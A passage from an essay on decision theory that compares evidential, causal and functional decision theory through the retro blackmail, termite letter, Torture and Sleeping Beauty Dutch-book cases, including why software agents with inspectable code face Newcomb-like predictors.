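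The same post questions whether such dispositions are useful overall. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty for people who would take only one. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, but the one-boxers get $1,000 and the two-boxers get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payoff depends on what people do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two problems, since each demon rewards people for a disposition. A reader comments that people often judge someone's character to decide whether to trust her, but hardly anybody punishes trustworthiness. Schwarz doubts that this supports FDT, because real people already care about integrity, fairness and their reputations.

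*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes interpreting theories like FDT as about commitment. On this interpretation, both sides could be right, Schwarz about what to do when facing a blackmailer and FDT about what to commit to beforehand.

This compromise doesn't settle retro blackmail. In counterfactual blackmail, a causalist can say that a rational machine would have bound itself if it could. In retro blackmail the machine can bind itself, but under CDT it should not. Pride would fail for the same reason. The researcher would leave the machine alone if its original code made it vengeful, but a machine without that trait would refuse to acquire it. A causalist must therefore defend declining the protection itself. The best defense is the two-boxers' argument that the forecast is out of the machine's control and binding itself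 can only make things worse. Someone who finds that convincing in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to reject it here, though the loss is easier to resent when the machine had a chance to avoid it.

### A threat and a piece of news

The termite predictor and the virus researcher both make money by forecasting how their victims will respond to a message, but the victim's response can affect different things in the two cases.

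| | Termite letter | Blackmail with the virus |
|---|---|---|
| What paying does once the message has come | Costs $1,000 and leaves the house as it was | Costs $100 million and prevents a loss of $150 million |
| What being a refuser does beforehand | Changes which owners get letters | Keeps the researcher from releasing the virus |
| Who pays after updating on the message | Evidential agents | Evidential and causal agents |

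If everyone in a town refused to pay when they received termite letters, the town would have just as many termites, whereas if everyone refused to pay blackmailers and the blackmailers could predict this, there would be no blackmail. Refusing is a good policy in both cases, but it prevents harm beyond the payment only in the second.

The cases also differ in that refusing after the message arrives saves the homeowner $1,000 but costs the machine an extra $50 million. Schwarz's objection to FDT therefore doesn't count against refusing in the termite case, where a causal agent who considers only her present options also keeps her money. In retro blackmail, an evidential agent's payment does stop the virus, so she isn't managing the news by paying. Anyone who thinks she should refuse needs a different argument from the one used in the termite case, such as an argument for choosing policies.

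To refuse in retro blackmail, a causal agent must both choose between policies and accept that her choice and the copy's choice depend on the same thing. She can refuse to answer the termite letter without accepting this.

### Why the victim is a machine

Soares and Fallenstein use software agents because other people can have access to their code. To predict a human, a blackmailer has to rely on her past behavior or her expression, but to predict a program, he can study its code or run it. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

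A prediction doesn't have to be perfect to put a system in a problem like Newcomb's. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know a system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Retro blackmail adds the possibility that someone has kept the system's original code. Even after the system has improved itself a great deal, that person could use the code to make forecasts that a causal successor would regard as beyond its influence.

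For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on a causal machine to repair its own decision theory. The designers have an advantage over the machine because they act before the original code exists. If they write a refusal to pay into the first version, every copy will have it, and doing so is rational even under CDT.

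## Is there a stronger case that evidential agents manage the news?

Lewis accused evidentialists of managing the news, by which he meant acting to get "good news about matters which you have no control over". Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* explains the usual causalist complaint, which is that EDT recommends whichever act is the best sign of how things are, even if a different act would do more good. Gallow thinks EDT's error is managing the wrong kind of news, because it doesn't distinguish good news about what nature has already provided from other good news.

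The homeowner who pays the termite predictor fits this description. She makes herself $1,000 poorer, and the good news she gets is about termites she can't affect. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that her case counts against EDT, but they think a case they call Torture, in which nobody has unusual powers of prediction, supports Lewis's charge more strongly.

### A light that John can rig

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns his fate, they put him in a cell for two rounds, in each of which a light flashes. If the coin landed heads, each flash is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed.

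If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. In round 2 there is no later light, so paying would only lose him the dollar. After the round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he decides the same way whenever he sees a red light. He cares a little about money and far more about not being tortured. He is now looking at a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

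Under CDT and FDT he keeps his dollar, because neither his act nor his decision procedure affects how the coin landed. Under EDT he pays. If he doesn't pay, nobody has rigged the device, so given the red light, the probability of tails is 90%. If he pays, he also pays at any other red light, which leaves two possible histories. If he sees red in both rounds, the second light is uninformative and the probability of tails is still 90%. If he sees green and then red, the two signals cancel out and the probability is 50%. He doesn't know which history he is in, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%, which is lower than the 90% he faces if he refuses.

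The next table shows what happens, on average, to 1,000 prisoners of each type.

| | Prisoners who would pay | Prisoners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners tortured | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners facing torture | 945 | 900 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners who will go free | 145 | 100 |
| Share of red lights seen by prisoners facing torture | 86.7% | 90% |
| Total paid | $1,090 | $0 |

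Paying produces 90 extra red lights. Half of them appear to prisoners who will go free, because a rigged light is red however the coin landed. The extra red lights make red weaker evidence of torture, but they don't save anyone from it.

If John treats each of these red lights as equally likely to be the one in front of him, paying lowers his probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points. If he would give $1,000,000 to avoid torture, that news is worth about $33,000 to him. Since someone who pays at one red light will usually pay at two, EDT would have him pay up to about $17,200 each time.

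### The second coin

The argument so far depends on a disputed rule about self-locating belief. Some philosophers accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, according to which evidence only about one's own place in the world should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. On this view, John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once. The same minimal rule would let a homeowner refuse to pay if she might be the predictor's simulation.

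Among the 1,000 payers, 590 see red at least once, and 495 of those face torture. The numbers are the same among the 1,000 refusers. If John follows the minimal rule, his probability of torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar even under EDT.

Isaacs and Levinstein point out a strange consequence of the thesis. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John can still tell which sequence he is watching, and it seems to be as good evidence about the coin as the single flash. But he was certain to see at least one green light and one red light, so the thesis implies that the flashes give him no evidence about the coin. Most writers on self-locating belief reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein would rather not assume it is false.

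They therefore add a second fair coin, adapting an idea of Titelbaum's. If it lands heads, the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2. If it lands tails, the order is reversed. John can now see at most one dim red light, so he never has the same experience twice. All the major views about self-locating belief then lead to the same calculation.

Suppose he sees a dim red light, and that he pays at every red light. If he faces torture and the dim light comes in round 1, it is red with probability 0.9. If it comes in round 2, it is red with probability 0.99, because either the first light was red and he rigged the second (0.9), or the first was green and the second turned out red anyway (0.09). If he will go free, the corresponding figures are 0.1 and 0.19. Each combination of the two coins has a probability of one quarter, so:

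P(torture | dim red, pays) = ¼(0.9 + 0.99) / ¼(0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) = 0.4725 / 0.545 ≈ 0.867

P(torture | dim red, refuses) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

The minimal rule no longer helps him, because a dim red light now rules out every world in which he doesn't see one.

This version relies more heavily on another assumption, that John's paying when the light is dim red is evidence that he also pays when it is bright red. If he is looking at a dim red light, only a payment he made after a bright red light could have rigged it, so paying now is good news only because of that connection. Without it, paying would cost him $1 and give him no evidence about the coin.

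Isaacs and Levinstein add that John would rather pay at every red light than at only one brightness. Their calculation method doesn't support this, because after he sees a dim red light, a policy of paying only at bright ones also gives torture a probability of 0.867 and costs him less. The case must stipulate that he decides the same way at every red light.

### What is John paying for?

Paying appeals to John only because he might be in round 2, when the payment can no longer affect any light. If he knew that he was in round 1, he would not pay, because paying would rig the next light but leave his current red light 90% reliable. If he knew that he was in round 2, he would pay, because paying would be a sign that he also pays in round 1, and so that the light in front of him may be rigged. In round 2, the probability of torture is about 84% if he pays and 90% if he refuses.

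Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with painful migraines. A biotech company predicts her migraines and warns her a day ahead. For an extra fee, it will also send her warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. The fee would not reduce her migraines, and paying it is no evidence that she will have fewer, so even EDT recommends against paying. But once a warning has arrived, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee, because the warning might then be false. John is in her position, except that he can get this kind of good news by paying now.

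This bears on Arif Ahmed's defense of EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), which argues that people make better decisions by thinking about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed replies that "ostrich-like" has several senses, and that every standard decision theory is ostrich-like in some of them, while not even EDT is in others. He prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic.

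EDT doesn't recommend the pill. An evidential agent evaluates acts by her current beliefs, and given those beliefs, taking the pill isn't evidence that everything is fantastic. Likewise, the homeowner who would pay the predictor $1,000 would pay nothing for a pill that convinced her that her house was sound. She wants a sound house, and if she makes a mistake, it is to treat evidence of a sound house as a reason for acting.

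Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT doesn't recommend direct manipulation of belief, and they don't want to argue about what "ostrich-like" means. They claim that EDT gives John bad advice because it mismanages news. They also write that an evidential agent will directly manipulate a signal to receive good news. John does manipulate the signal, but that description makes him sound more like Ahmed's pill-taker than he is. He would refuse to rig the lights if offered the chance before round 1, and he doesn't expect the red light he creates to comfort him.

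Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that an agent shouldn't value an act for what it indicates about something she can't influence, such as how the coin landed. An evidentialist can resist this conclusion in the same way as with the termite letter. Before any light flashes, a policy of paying is no evidence about the coin. The policy costs $1.09 on average and leaves the probability of torture at 50%, so an agent who follows updateless EDT refuses to pay. The Torture case shows a problem with combining evidential reasoning and updating on the red light, but it doesn't show which of the two causes the problem.

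### Torture beside the termite letter

| | Termite letter | Torture |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the prediction | An honest outsider with remarkable accuracy | John, about his own choices |
| What paying does to the signal | Nothing, since the letter has already come | Makes the next light red, if there is one |
| Chance of the bad outcome if the agent pays | 0% | 86.7% |
| Chance of the bad outcome if the agent refuses | 100% | 90% |
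| What can keep an evidential agent from paying | Ratification, if the predictor forecasts decisions and not acts | Ratification, and in the first version the minimal rule |

Isaacs and Levinstein see two main advantages in their case: the agent directly manipulates the signal, and the story doesn't involve an exotic predictor. Someone who doubts that anyone could predict a homeowner's response so accurately may still grant that John would react the same way to two red lights. They add that the argument still works if John is slightly less than certain that he would. The memory loss is strange, but they don't think it makes John irrational, and for readers who disagree they suggest a variant with twins who are sure to make the same choices.

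The simpler setting has a much weaker correlation. Paying shifts the probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 100 for the probability of termites. The termite case also needs no stipulation about how the homeowner would behave on another occasion, and its verdict doesn't depend on how she should think about where or when she is, unless she suspects that the predictor is simulating her.

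On self-knowledge, Torture compares less favorably than Isaacs and Levinstein suggest. They write that the tickle defense obviously fails there because what matters is John's actual choice, not any inclination he feels beforehand. But his two choices presumably match because the same beliefs and desires produce both. If he can tell from an urge to pay that he would also have paid in the other round, handing over the dollar gives him no further news, as Eells argued about hidden causes in general. Their answer is convincing only if nothing John can observe before he chooses reveals what he does in the other round.

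Isaacs and Levinstein do accept that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's verdict. Suppose John has decided to pay, and has therefore decided the same in the other round. If he kept his dollar through some last-second slip, he would save $1, and the slip would be no sign that he had slipped in the other round too. So paying is not ratifiable. They set this aside, partly because their target is EDT in its classic form. The termite letter is harder to escape in this way, because we can stipulate that the predictor foresees slips, whereas nobody in Torture is watching for them.

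They also claim that there is "no good sense" in which evidential agents outperform causal agents in Torture. Payers are poorer, and their captors torture them just as often. However, an evidentialist who compares only people with the same evidence can point to the prisoners who see a dim red light. Of 2,000 payers, 1,090 see it, and 945 of those face torture. Of 2,000 refusers, 1,000 see it, and 900 of those face torture. The payers in this group do better, just as payers do among people who received the termite letter, and for an equally unimpressive reason. Their payments brought some people into the group who were going to go free anyway.

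### Earlier attempts

Philosophers had already looked for cases in which EDT gives plainly bad advice. Greene cites both Arntzenius's baseball case and Soares and Fallenstein's paper as sources of a "why ain'cha rich" objection to EDT. In the baseball case, an evidential agent who is told in advance whether her bet will win always bets on the Red Sox, who lose 90% of the time.

Wells, who also rejects EDT, agrees with Ahmed and Price that this case fails, and argues that it confuses the agent's point of view before the predictor speaks with her point of view afterwards. EDT never recommends a bet that she expects, at the time, to do worse. Before the predictor speaks, she expects a bet on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend it. Afterwards, EDT recommends the bet, but she now expects it to do better.

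Wells adds that the causal agent too would pay a small fee to silence the predictor. Suppose she hears that her bet will lose. CDT then favors the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But if her bet is going to lose, the Yankees win exactly when she bets on the Red Sox. She must therefore think it more than two-thirds likely that she will bet on the Red Sox, which she can't think if she knows that she follows CDT and that it favors the Yankees. So she can't expect to bet on the Yankees every time, which is why she would pay the fee. The termite letter and Torture don't have this problem, because CDT favors refusing whatever the agent expects to do.

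Wells meant his own case, with the check, the invoice and the light, to repair these faults. In this case, the evidential agent loses $1,000 a round on average, while the causal agent gains $1,000. The result doesn't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential agent who sees the light on values buying the box at about $2,900 and taking it for free at about $2,700.

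In reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's story might describe. Ahmed argues that in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which both have the same opportunities and followers of CDT end up worse off. Isaacs and Levinstein accept his complaint that Wells's two agents have different beliefs about their later choices, while Weatherson doubts that it is fair. Torture avoids the dispute because the only later choice that matters to John's decision is one he is certain will match it.

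Evidential agents also pay to avoid information in other cases. In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it. Under EDT she therefore pays the $1. Wells describes a nearly identical case with a 90% accurate predictor, in which an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000. This conflicts with a theorem of I. J. Good's, which implies that free evidence is always worth having before a decision.

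Isaacs and Levinstein consider Optional Newcomb less damaging than Torture, even though the agent pays to stay ignorant, because her dollar stops her later self from making a choice that she can already see would be worse. John's dollar doesn't protect him from any later decision. A homeowner who expects to pay the termite predictor has the same reason as the agent in Optional Newcomb to have her mail blocked. In Wells's version, evidential agents also remain richer on average than causal agents, even after paying the fee.

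The attempt closest to Torture is in Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). Beauty wakes on Monday, and again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can buy a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". The next table shows her gains if she accepts every bet.

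| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 (one bet) | +18 (two bets) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should accept the first bet, which costs 20 and has an expected payout of 21. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and a black room came before. The second coin therefore has a two-thirds chance of having landed on "opposite". Under CDT, the second bet is worth 22 and costs 24, so she declines it.

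Under EDT, accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black one, since her situation there is exactly parallel. If the coin landed on "opposite", she gains 18 from the two bets together, and otherwise she loses 24. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She then loses 2 overall however the coins land. Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. Betting in a black room loses money only if the history is black followed by grey, and she has excluded that history because she is in a white room.

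Conitzer thinks she should treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one, unless she has some special reason to believe that color affects her decisions. Similarly, if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right. An evidentialist who accepts this comparison would find it hard to deny that John's choice at a dim light is evidence about his choice at a bright one.

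How Beauty should reason is still disputed. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the view that she should give heads a probability of one-half in the original problem, and argues that CDT isn't a suitable theory for it. But Conitzer's bets exploit EDT whichever answer she gives to the original problem. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) concludes that a causal agent who weights worlds by the number of awakenings, by contrast, avoids Dutch books if she knows the bets in advance, her bets don't affect her later awakenings or the results of other bets, and she faces the same bet whenever she has the same information.

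Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two Beauties who think alike bet from a joint account, though he is less sure that a loss shared between two people proves either of them irrational. His bets exploit only the evidence that an agent's choice gives about similar choices, made by herself or by someone like her. They don't apply when an act is evidence about something else, such as a lesion or a demon's decision. He allows that evidentialists could respond by restricting their theory to this second kind of evidence, although he doubts that this can be done coherently. The restriction would save John as well, since his payment is evidence about the coin only because it is evidence about his choice in the other round. It would not save the homeowner, who would still treat her payment as evidence about her house.
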